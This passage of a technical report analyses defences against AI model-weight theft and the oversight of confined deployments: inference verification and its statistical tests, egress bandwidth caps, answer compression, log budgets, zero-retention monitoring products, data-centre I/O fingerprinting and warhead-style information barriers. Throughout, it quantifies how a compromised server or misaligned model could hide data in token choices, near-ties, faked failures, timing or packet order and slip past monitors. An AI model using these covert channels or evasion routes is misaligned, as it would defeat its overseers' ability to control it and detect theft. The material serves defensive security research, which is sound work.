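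The paper gives the false-positive rate as 10^-2 in one place and 10^-2 percent in another. The result plots show the rate in percent, so the correct figure is 0.01%, or one honest token in 10,000. At that rate, a 500-token honest answer has a 5% chance of containing a false positive. At 1%, nearly every such answer would contain one. Even the lower rate is too high for a host to treat each flag as a theft. If each of the 100,000 daily conversations in the running example contains one 500-token answer, a full check would flag about 5,000 honest tokens a day.

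### Combining weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine flags from many answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) proposed a method and tested it against working attacks on four models. They compared it with a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token.

The simple rule raised a false alarm in nearly every run of 250 honest answers. This is expected at the 0.01% false-positive rate per token, since each run contained between 52,000 and 112,000 tokens, enough for about 5 to 11 false positives. The rule also missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed, because that thief chose only among tokens with nearly the highest logits, which the rule classifies as suspicious at worst.

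The new method works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that was not a near-tie, and 0 otherwise. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often this happens in honest answers, and λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier answers. If the server is honest, the expected factor is at most 1, so the bets make no profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the risk that q is too low, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. They run seven such bets, each with a different definition of a near-tie, and average the stakes.

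This method caught the thief without the seed in every run, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. That thief was hiding between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token. A thief who knows the seed can restrict the hidden message to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur, and is much harder to catch:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Runs with an alarm within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
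| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, whose honest runs differed more often and by wider margins. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested only four models, so they do not conclude that this design is the cause. They also drew all the runs for each setting from one set of 250 answers, so the percentages may not hold for other deployments.

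At 0.030 bits per token, the thief sent about 2,100 hidden bits in 250 answers without triggering an alarm, enough for eight 256-bit encryption keys. This rate is consistent with the accepted-token bound, which allows up to 0.08 bits per token.

A host can make the attack harder by withholding the probabilities of the leading tokens, which the accomplice in these tests used to decode the message. Some interfaces return these probabilities with each answer, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's does not. Without them, a thief would need a slower code that the accomplice can read from the text alone.

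### Prompts chosen by an attacker

Both teams used ordinary prompts, but an accomplice who is also a user can choose prompts that produce more near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues call the effect of such prompts an open question. They did test prompts of up to 12,000 tokens and found that the limit on hidden information loosened only slightly.

Mathematics sets some limit on what a prompt can do. At a temperature of 1, the chance that the two leading totals are within a small distance ε of each other is about

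ε · (1 − Σ p_i²)

where p_i is the probability of token i. This is largest when many tokens are equally likely, and it never exceeds ε. In the tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, the leading totals were within about 0.04 of each other for 2% of tokens, half of the maximum. A prompt that made all tokens equally likely would therefore only about double the number of near-ties. A prompt might also increase the rounding errors themselves, for example by changing how a mixture-of-experts model routes its tokens, and this calculation does not cover that.

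Unusual prompts create another problem for the betting method, because its guarantee assumes that prompts resemble those the host used to estimate q. If users' habits change, the host has to estimate q again using answers from a server it knows to be honest.

### What the check depends on

The bound covers only information leaked through the choice of tokens. Rinberg and colleagues assume that no information leaves the server in other ways, such as through the timing of its answers, and that every outgoing message is a reply to a logged prompt. The logs must also be complete and accurate, which is a strong assumption given that about 10% of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face incident was missing from the transcripts.

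The seeds have to come from a source that the server cannot influence. If the server could try about 1,000 seeds and keep the answer that matched its message under a prearranged code, it could hide 10 bits in an answer that passes every check.

The host must also choose the answers to check at random and keep the choice secret. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. Sampling works well against the theft of model weights, which takes a very large number of answers, but it works badly for small secrets because the accepted-token bound does not apply to unchecked answers. A thief willing to take a risk could put a 256-bit key into 16 tokens of a single answer, using the full 16 bits of each. If the host checks 1% of answers, the thief has a 99% chance of going undetected.

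To protect small secrets, the host has to check every answer before releasing it. Based on the speed of the one-pass check, this would take roughly 10% to 33% more computing. The host could then regenerate the answer after a false positive. Even so, at 0.08 bits per token, a thief could still send the key in 3,200 tokens, or about seven 500-token answers.

The method also cannot detect a misaligned model that encodes a signal in its wording, because an honest re-run would produce the same words. Inference verification establishes that an answer came from the right model, but not that the model is trustworthy. It therefore protects against compromised serving software, but a host that distrusts the model itself still has to limit what the model can output and who receives it.

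### Checking that the right program ran

Karvonen and colleagues use the same comparison to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. Their main method averages how far each recorded token fell short of the winning total over many tokens. They tested it on three models, with about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. The method distinguished a model from a cheaper copy with 4-bit weights almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing intermediate results less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

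Hardware differences make small changes harder to detect. When the researchers accepted honest runs from several types of equipment as normal, their standard score could no longer reliably detect two small changes to Qwen3-30B. One was a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The other was a bug that made the model choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time, which resembles a hidden message of 0.01 bits per token. Giving more weight to rare, large differences made both changes detectable again.

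Karvonen and colleagues also developed a faster check that compares compressed records of the model's internal activations. It can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens without the seed, but it does not test how the server chose its tokens. A thief could write any text, run it through the correct model and record matching activations, so this check alone would not stop a leak.

An overseer could also use inference verification to check that the classifier behind a one-bit alarm ran. The conference version of *DiFR* describes checking any logged request retroactively. A trusted machine inside could re-run the classifier on randomly chosen conversations and compare the results with the recorded verdicts. Rounding errors could change a yes-or-no verdict only when the score is very close to the threshold. These checks would expose a host that had switched off the classifier or replaced it with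 a weaker one, but not one that kept harmful conversations out of the log.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) similarly compares a provider's run with an ideal calculation at full numerical precision. Anyone who re-runs the model needs a copy of its weights, which a regulator may not have. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead uses cryptographic proofs that anyone can check without the weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one recorded run took about 13.9 hours, but checking the proof took 46 seconds. The proof covered 5 of the 163 parts of the calculation, so if the parts are chosen at random, it has a 3% chance of including any particular false part. The proof was 4.34 megabytes, or about 36 million bits, so sending it to an outside overseer could open a much larger channel than the alarm it is meant to support.

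### Removing the rounding differences

If two honest runs always matched exactly, every accepted set would contain one token and the bound would fall to zero. Some newer serving programs are designed to produce exact matches. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens quickly, then replays them with a fixed order of additions and releases them only if they match. *MarginGate* (2026) saves time by replaying only the near-ties. On two models, it made the output fully repeatable while replaying 15% to 19% of the steps. This was only at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token.

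Repeatable output makes the verifier's job easier, because any mismatch is then evidence of a fault or an attack. The verification server is still needed, because a thief who controls the serving software can ignore the procedure.

### Full records inside, a verdict outside

Inference verification uses much more information than it has to release. The verifier must have the prompts, answers, seeds and weights, and in the running example a day's transcripts alone take up about 300 megabytes. All of this can stay inside the facility. The overseer needs only to know whether the checks passed, which takes one bit a day.

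The verification server could itself leak the weights if a thief took it over. Rinberg and colleagues suggest blocking everything it sends except its decision. They also recommend keeping it separate from the main servers, possibly under different staff. The verification server can run simpler, slower software, which makes it easier to inspect.

To prevent later tampering with the logs, Rinberg and colleagues propose cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if any part of the record does. A host could send the overseer one 256-bit hash a day, and an inspector could later use it to check the stored logs. But a dishonest logging program could send a secret key in place of the hash, and the overseer could not tell without access to the logs. The trusted machine inside therefore has to recompute each hash before the hash is sent out.

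## Capped outbound links around model weights

An egress cap is a hard limit on how much data can leave a facility in a given time. Because model weights are large, a cap makes them slow to steal. If the only link out of a building carries at most 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who controls every computer inside still can't send out more than that, whatever code they use. Checks on a model's answers require complete logs, seeds the server cannot influence and an honest verification server, but an egress cap works without any of these.

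The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed such limits in a 2024 post. Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), which builds on that proposal, adds that a cap is easy to inspect. The software should need fewer than 200 lines of code, and a slow enough cable would enforce the cap without any code.

The cap has to apply to the facility's total outbound traffic, because an attacker can send the weights out through many servers at once. Rinberg gives the example of an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own limit of 1 megabit per second, together they could send a terabyte in 13 minutes.

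### Weights, adapters and keys under the same cap

In the running example, the weights fill 1 terabyte. Suppose the host handles 100,000 conversations a day and sends the overseer a 10-kilobyte log of each. The logs total 1 gigabyte a day, or about 93 kilobits per second. The table compares a cap at that rate with a lower and a higher one.

| Cap | Data per day | Time to send the weights | Time to send a 100-megabyte adapter | Time to send a 256-bit key |
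|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | 10.8 megabytes | 254 years | 9 days | 0.26 seconds |
| 93 kilobits per second | 1 gigabyte | 1,000 days | 2.4 hours | 0.003 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 10.8 gigabytes | 93 days | 13 minutes | 0.0003 seconds |

*How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, by Brown and Mazeika, reports that thieves can compress weights by up to 16 times with little loss. A host therefore has to base its cap on the compressed size, which would be 62.5 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model.

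The adapter in the table is a small file of changes that fits a general model to one organisation's work. Rinberg considers an organisation that runs a public model with a private adapter of this size. The adapter is the only part worth stealing, and an attacker could copy it out in less than a morning under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day.

A cap that works for model weights does not protect small secrets. Even the slowest cap in the table is useless for protecting a key. Cutting that cap a thousandfold, to 1 bit per second, would delay the theft by about four minutes and limit the overseer to 10.8 kilobytes a day.

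### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls in May, when the company released Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic described the bandwidth controls as experimental and many of the others as established good practice.

The company expected to reach the point where stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of its systems. It did not claim that its limits were already low enough to stop a theft. The first benefit came from setting the limits, because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and how. This helped them detect and respond to attacks. Unusual use of bandwidth can also reveal a theft in progress, which security systems can then block.

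In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put egress controls first in a list of ten notable security measures. It said they make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. This description doesn't give the limit on outbound data, so an outsider can't use it to calculate how long a theft would take.

The February report says the whole security program is meant to protect against most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not the most capable states or insiders with continuing access to systems that process the weights. A cap limits every attacker who uses the link, whatever their skill, but a state might instead recruit somebody who can raise the limit or carry the weights out on a drive. Hacking by AI systems is also a growing concern. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was the main reason for changes in that report,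 including those to the appendix on weight security.

Anthropic saw the caps as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to simulate this on a very small scale, with isolated networks and "green lines" for limited remote connections. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that after early discussions it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its work, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on the physical security such a network would need.

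### Weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and government specialists, has a more detailed design. It published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March. Security Level 5 (SL5) means protection against the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers. The draft describes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

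The draft puts the weights in a weight enclave, a group of machines in one building. The enclave belongs to a larger network that has no outside connections, and only code that has passed testing and carries a digital signature may run in it. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, even to the rest of the network. The aim is to prevent theft of the weights even if nobody notices the attempt. Because data could also escape by radio, the draft calls for shielded racks.

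Thiergart and colleagues state that the limit assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. To keep those outputs small, they suggest moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or processing results there and releasing only what people outside need. For example, an organisation can combine many results into one, or remove the model's reasoning from its answers. It can also have the protected model write only a general plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside then carries out.

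Removing the reasoning saves bandwidth but takes away some of the best evidence of misbehaviour. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would therefore have to run inside the enclave, where it could read everything without using the outbound link. But each new version would have to be tested and signed before it could run, so the monitor might be slow to catch up with new kinds of misuse. The draft leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions.

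The assumption about size holds easily in the running example. A day's transcripts take up about 300 megabytes, so even the compressed weights are as large as seven months of transcripts. The assumption fails for a large commercial service. Rinberg estimates that OpenAI's models write about 1 terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of one model's weights. A cap high enough to let the answers through would also let the weights out in about a day. A reader of Rinberg's post put the figures at 1 to 10 terabytes for both the weights and the daily text from one data centre, and Rinberg largely agreed. Both estimates involve a lot of guesswork about how much text the companies' models produce.

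Where outputs are this large, the draft calls for alternative controls. One candidate is inference verification, which Rinberg and colleagues found would slow the theft of weights through a model's answers by a factor of more than 200.

Thiergart and colleagues do not set a rate for the cap either. They say it should depend on the size of the model and the expected attackers, and they list the exact thresholds as an open question. Anything too large for the link has to travel on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model at several sites. A drive may also hold the entire model, so once it leaves the enclave, the security of the weights depends on the drive's encryption and on the people who carry it.

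### Compressing answers to tighten the cap

A provider can lower its cap without cutting off its users if it compresses the answers first. In a 2026 study, Rinberg and colleagues measured how much three methods could compress text.

The first method compresses the answer without loss. A small language model predicts each token, and arithmetic coding encodes a token with predicted probability p in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a 50% probability takes 1 bit, and one with a 0.1% probability takes about 10. The receiver runs the same model to decode the text. On real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 0.18 of its original size, counting about 2 bytes for each original token. Adapters trained on particular topics, such as programming or fiction, lowered the ratio to 0.09, or 0.10 when the system had to choose the adapter from the user's prompt alone. The ratio for gzip, a common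 compression program, was 0.77.

The second method asks the large model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compression. On competition mathematics problems, this lowered the ratio from 0.073 to 0.039, and to 0.034 when the researchers kept the most compressible of ten versions. The rewritten answers were about a quarter as long as the originals, but their compressed size fell by only about half because they contained less of the predictable filler that compresses well.

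In the third method, a small model on the receiving end of the capped link drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model answers each question with one bit, and the small model revises its draft. The questions don't have to cross the link, because the large model can run a copy of the small one to generate the same questions. Ten bits are sent in place of an answer that would take thousands, a compression ratio between 0.0006 and 0.004.

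The next table applies these ratios to a provider that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day and has 1 terabyte of weights, assuming the cap is just large enough for the compressed text.

| Method | Compressed size as a share of the original | Days to send 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction by a small model | 0.18 | 6 |
| Prediction with topic adapters | 0.09 to 0.10 | 10 to 11 |
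| Brief rewriting, then prediction | 0.034 to 0.039 | 26 to 29 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 250 to 1,700 |

The method in the last row is far from practical use. Among problems that the larger models could solve and the small one could not, the ten answers let the small model solve between 7% and 72%, depending on the test. Much of this improvement didn't come from the large model. The small model solved 36% of these programming problems when it answered its own questions, compared with 38% when the large model answered them. On one set of competition mathematics problems, it solved 11% by itself and 7% with the large model's answers. The large model was also given the correct solution during the main tests, which it would not have in ordinary use. Asking 100 questions instead of ten produced only small and inconsistent gains.

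The other methods are closer to practical use, but decoding works only if both copies of the small model make exactly the same predictions. The rounding differences that complicate inference verification can therefore garble the rest of a message. The table also leaves out the spare capacity that a real cap needs for busy periods.

A commenter on Rinberg's post objected that somebody would notice if every answer failed for a whole day, so a thief who wanted to stay hidden could use only part of the link. Rinberg agreed that this would slow the theft. A thief who can take over only a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long. The cap works whether or not anyone detects the theft, but this extra delay depends on someone noticing the missing answers.

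The cap holds even if a thief controls the compression program, because it limits how much data leaves, whatever the content. But compression makes the content harder to inspect. Well-compressed text and encrypted weights both look like random data, so a guard at the exit has to decompress each message before checking it.

### The share for monitoring logs

For weight theft, a byte of logs is as dangerous as a byte of answers, so the risk added by logging depends on how much it raises the total cap. For a provider that already sends out 1 terabyte of answers a day, a gigabyte of daily logs adds only 0.1%. If all the users are inside the facility, as they may be in a confined deployment, the answers never cross the link and the logs largely determine the cap.

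Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Model Weight Exfiltration*, say that a data centre can cap logging at small sizes, while it can't do the same to answers without breaking the service. They don't say how small. A host can work out how much it can afford by dividing the compressed size of the weights by the number of days for which they have to stay safe:

| Time the cap has to provide | Total data per day | Log per conversation |
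|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.1 gigabytes | 21 kilobytes |
| 2 years | 86 megabytes | 860 bytes |

The first row suits a host that is confident of detecting and stopping a theft within a month. It can send the full 10-kilobyte logs and use about half of the cap. The second row is for a host that wants to rely on the cap alone until newer models have made the stolen one much less valuable. It has to cut its logs to less than a tenth of that size. Even logs that short would need separate privacy protection.

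Nobody appears to have measured whether 860 bytes would be enough for an overseer. Companies that monitor their own systems have had little reason to find out, because their monitors can read the complete records. The answer depends on what the log is for, since judging a flagged case takes far more detail than reporting an alarm.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own coding agents gives a rough idea of how much human reviewers read. In its February report, Anthropic says a model flagged about 10,000 cases a week, a second model removed common false positives, and a third summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. If a confined deployment did the same, with all three models running inside it, and each transcript took up 1 megabyte, sending out the 20 transcripts would require about 265 bits per second, roughly a quarter of the slowest cap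 considered above.

This is a record of what one company chose to read, and 20 transcripts may be too few. Anthropic also tested the first model on 187 synthetic attacks, and the model caught 91% of them. It had access to all of the agent's actions, so its detection rate could be much lower on a shortened log.

Researchers could directly measure how long a monitor's logs need to be by giving it shorter and shorter logs of the same attacks, at a fixed false-positive rate, until its detection rate starts to fall. The result would apply only to the kinds of misuse tested, and attackers who learned what the logs left out could hide their activity in those omissions. The host could make this riskier for them by keeping full logs inside and letting the overseer request a few at random. Ten full logs a day would add only 100 kilobytes, about 0.1% of the two-year cap.

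Investigating a serious incident takes far more data than routine monitoring. If each of the 1,300 or so transcripts that METR and Redwood analysed at OpenAI took up 1 megabyte, sending them out would take up the whole two-year cap for 15 days. Rinberg suggests a token bucket, like the ones in Metere's monitor, which would let the host send a larger report after a few quiet days. For an investigation this large, investigators would do better to examine the logs where they are stored, as METR and Redwood did.

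## Oversight where the overseer may not read the content

Banks, hospitals and government agencies often cannot let an outside company read their conversations with an AI system, even if the oversight channel could carry complete transcripts. Developers now offer them arrangements in which software checks the conversations and the developer's staff see very little. Depending on the arrangement, the overseer may receive a category and a severity rating, a series of hashes, or nothing.

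### What zero data retention keeps

Under zero data retention, a developer still processes every prompt on its own servers but promises not to store it. If the running example worked this way, all 2.4 billion bits of the day's transcripts would reach the developer. The promise limits what the developer keeps and who can look at it, so the customer depends on the developer's software and honesty, whereas a narrow link would limit how much information even a dishonest developer could receive.

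Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes an older version of zero data retention, now called Legacy ZDR, in which the company stores neither prompts nor responses after returning an answer. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules. Its retention terms do not give the format of these results, so any estimate of their size is a guess. In the running example, a yes or no for each conversation would come to 100,000 bits a day, and ten 8-bit risk scores for each conversation would come to 8 million.

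Flagged conversations are a bigger exception, because Anthropic may keep their full text for up to two years. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the stored conversations could include about 73,000 harmless ones.

OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. The logs can contain prompts, responses, and metadata derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Zero data retention removes the customer's content from the logs, but OpenAI does not say that it removes the metadata. The company may therefore know, for example, that a request scored high for weapons without having the request itself. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report.

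OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately. They can catch a request that is harmful by itself, but they can easily miss an attack made up of many ordinary-looking steps.

### Misuse spread over many requests

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A rough calculation shows why a monitor needs memory to catch such cases. Suppose an attack consists of 200 requests and the monitor gives every request a suspicion score. The scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 0 for harmless requests and 0.3 for attack requests.

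If the monitor judges each request separately and flags one harmless request in 10,000, it has a 6% chance of flagging any part of the attack. If it adds up all 200 scores and flags one harmless series in 10,000, it catches the attack 70% of the time. Adding up the scores also raises far fewer false alarms, since judging requests separately would flag about 2% of harmless series of the same length.

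For this reason, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention with Claude Fable 5, and the rule also covers later models of that class, including Fable 5.2. Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed systems that keep the records in storage the customer controls while the developer's software scans them for patterns. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, in August.

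Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. A month of transcripts from the running example would take up only about 9 gigabytes of the customer's storage. When the automated systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security staff. Pogorelec reports that the Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses.

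OpenAI's system sends the full alert to the customer and only its category and severity to OpenAI, which uses them to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of categories or the frequency of alerts. If there were 16 categories and four severity levels, each alert would carry 6 bits. If one conversation in 1,000 produced an alert, an honest monitor would send about 1,700 bits a day in the running example, including the information conveyed by which conversations it flagged. A dishonest monitor that could attach any alert to any conversation could send about 600,000 bits a day. The customer has reason to care about the larger figure because the developer writes the software that reads the records.

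Who receives an alert affects which misuse the system can stop. An alert that only the customer sees is useful if a thief has stolen the customer's access key, because the customer can cancel it, but useless if the customer is planning the attack. Anthropic's announcement names the customer as the recipient of alerts and does not mention a copy for Anthropic. OpenAI can at least close the account, but it cannot distinguish an authorised test of a bank's defences from a real break-in using only a category and severity rating. The customer decides whether to clear this up by sharing the conversations, which is the final step of a staged release.

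The developer may also be unable to tell a customer's users apart. Anthropic suggests that customers attach an ID to each user's requests so that it can trace violations more precisely, and that they hash the IDs to protect privacy. A plain hash of an email address gives little protection, because anyone with a list of the 20,000 users' addresses could hash them all instantly and compare the results. Adding a secret key to the hash would prevent this and still let the developer link requests from the same user.

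OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. Under one alternative, Private Retention, it stores the content encrypted and bars human review unless the law requires it. It can also impose Safety Retention to investigate or prevent severe risks, which allows its staff to read conversations that classifiers have flagged.

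| Arrangement | Where conversations remain | What the developer's staff may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Legacy ZDR | Nowhere, except flagged ones | Classifier results, flagged conversations |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's storage | No conversations |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nowhere, except flagged images | Flagged images, possibly classifier outputs |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage, except flagged images | Category and severity, flagged images |
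| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI's storage, encrypted | Category and severity, flagged images |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's storage, if flagged | Flagged conversations and images |

### Private clouds

Amazon runs other developers' models for its own customers through a service called Bedrock. Customers must turn on data retention to use Anthropic's newest models there, but Anthropic states that the retained data stays with Amazon. Amazon also operates the new safeguards on Bedrock, and the entire data flow remains in its environment, so Anthropic receives no conversations. Anthropic's retention terms do not specify whether Amazon passes on any alarms or counts, so the number of bits that reach Anthropic could be zero.

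This makes it harder to catch an attacker who uses several services. Suppose the attacker in the earlier calculation sends 100 requests through Bedrock and 100 directly to Anthropic. With the same false-positive rate as before, each monitor catches its half 24% of the time. The chance that at least one catches the attack is 42%, compared with 70% for a monitor that sees all 200 requests. A daily count of alarms in each of ten categories would take about 100 bits and would show Anthropic when a new kind of misuse was growing, but not that the two halves belonged to the same attack.

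Apple goes further by designing its servers so that its own staff cannot see inside them. *Private Cloud Compute*, which Apple published in 2024, describes the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones and computers. These servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote access for debugging. The only logs and metrics that can leave a server are those Apple has specified in advance and audited. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard to link requests from one person.

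Such telemetry can show that servers are crashing or that traffic has doubled. It is not meant to show what anyone asked for, so an overseer could not use it to find a person planning an attack. Apple's description does not give the number of metrics or how often servers send them. A server that sent fifty 16-bit counters every minute could transmit at most about 1.15 million bits a day. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, so outsiders can check which fields exist. Most customers cannot inspect a developer's classifier in this way.

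### Classified networks

A developer that supplies a copy of its model for an isolated network receives no reports unless the host agrees to send them. On a classified network, the host may not even be allowed to tell the developer what the host's staff use the model for.

OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the US Department of War avoids this because OpenAI runs the safety software itself. The agreement allows "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI's three red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people. OpenAI said that its classifiers and staff with security clearances would help it check compliance.

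Staff with clearances can read evidence without taking it off the network. They could then use 3 bits a day to give the rest of the company a verdict on each red line. OpenAI's public account does not specify what leaves the network, how often, or whether the department can block a report, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

The transcripts may not contain evidence of a violation, which is a harder problem. A request to match two lists of phone numbers looks the same whether the numbers belong to foreign suspects or to ordinary citizens, and whether or not a court has approved the search. A classifier can recognise a request to aim a weapon much more easily than it can tell whether a person will approve the strike. To detect such violations, reviewers with security clearance would also need the department's records of targets and authorisations, which OpenAI does not claim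 to have.

### Fingerprinting all the traffic of a data centre

Rival governments would trust each other even less than a developer and its customer. If they agreed to limit certain uses of AI, each would want to know that the other was not running undeclared work, but neither would let the other read its traffic. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to collect evidence first and examine it later.

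A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world computes hashes of all the data that enters or leaves. Only the hashes go to the inspector. The operator must store the original data for as long as the agreement requires. The inspector can later pick any hash and challenge the operator to produce the data behind it. The data goes to a separate verification facility, which checks that it matches the hash, re-runs the declared computation and tests whether the agreement allows it. The inspector does not see the data.

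If the device sends one 256-bit hash for each second of traffic, it sends 22 million bits a day. These bits reveal very little if the device computes them correctly, because nobody can work backwards from a good hash to a large block of data. But short, predictable messages are as easy to guess as the hashed email addresses, so each hash should cover many messages or include some random data. The number of hashes may also show how busy the data centre is unless the device sends them at a constant rate.

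If the inspector challenged 100 of those seconds at random each day, the verification facility could answer with 100 bits. An operator with undeclared traffic in 1% of the seconds would have a 63% chance of being caught on the first day and about a 99% chance within five days. An operator that sent one short, undeclared message would probably escape detection.

### Devices that neither side has to trust

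An inspector who supplied the hash processor could use it to steal data, and an operator who supplied it could forge the hashes. Cankaya and colleagues' design does not require both sides to trust the processor. The inspector supplies it, and a passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends. The operator has the original data, so it can recompute each hash and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The operator also controls when the hashes go out, to stop the processor from signaling through their timing. The inspector uses another splitter to check that the operator has not altered the hashes.

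Ordinary network traffic contains random numbers, such as the starting number of a connection, which either side could use to hide a message. The device replaces them with numbers from a coin-flip protocol. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and write a 1 wherever the bits differ and a 0 wherever they match, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. The result is random as long as one side chose at random. Both sides can read it, though, so the protocol would not suit the noise in a differentially private count.

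The order of data packets could carry far more information. At 100 gigabits per second, a 10-millisecond window can hold 625,000 small packets. Varying only the number of packets carries about 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits per second. If every packet belonged to a different connection and the sender could order them freely, the order could carry about 1.1 billion bits per second. The proposal therefore fixes the number of packets for each connection in each window and puts the connections in a standard order. An operator can still signal by opening or closing connections.

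Cankaya and colleagues estimate what two other routes could carry after these defences:

- **The wording of answers:** Re-running a model still leaves about 0.1 hidden bits per token because of rounding differences. A data centre with 200,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could hide 40 million bits per second. It could send out a 1-terabyte model in a little over two days.
- **Faked failures:** A data centre of that size might have 96 genuine hardware failures a day. If the operator chooses where in an 8,000-token answer each failure occurs, it can send about 13 bits each time, or 1,250 a day.

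The first figure assumes that the operator uses every chip at full speed and controls all the answers. In the running example, with one 500-token answer per conversation, the same rate would give 5 million bits a day. The second figure counts only where an answer breaks off, so an operator that also chose which customer's answer to break could send more. Even so, the wording of answers could leak far more, and that leak would disappear if the verification facility could reproduce each answer exactly.

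The fingerprints cover only data that crosses the tapped cables, so they cannot reveal secret work that stays inside. A small result, such as whether an experiment succeeded, could also get out through a faked failure. Other routes, such as radio signals, need separate defences. The researchers have simulated part of the design in software at about 39 megabits per second, but nobody has built the device.

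### Information barriers in warhead inspection

Arms-control scientists worked on a similar problem long before anyone proposed inspecting AI data centres. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal the design. An information barrier takes the measurement inside a closed device and shows only whether the object passes. If the detector records counts in 4,096 energy channels of 16 bits each, the barrier reduces 65,536 bits of measurement data to one.

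The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, built a barrier of this kind. It measured gamma rays and used coloured lights to show whether an object contained plutonium suitable for weapons. The inspector needs to know that the device's result is correct, and the host needs to know that the device reveals nothing else. One solution is for the two sides to design it together, build several copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. If the host has tampered with one of ten copies, the inspector has only a 10% chance of using it.

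The treaty also has to fix the threshold, because an inspector who could change it after each measurement could find the secret value by repeatedly halving its possible range, much like the questions about a key in Smith's example. Ten measurements would locate the value to within about a thousandth of that range.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method in 2014, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, that does not need electronics to hide a secret measurement. Suppose a genuine warhead would add f counts on average to a particular detector. The host secretly loads the detector beforehand with N − f counts on average, where N is a public number. After the measurement, the expected total is

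(N − f) + f = N

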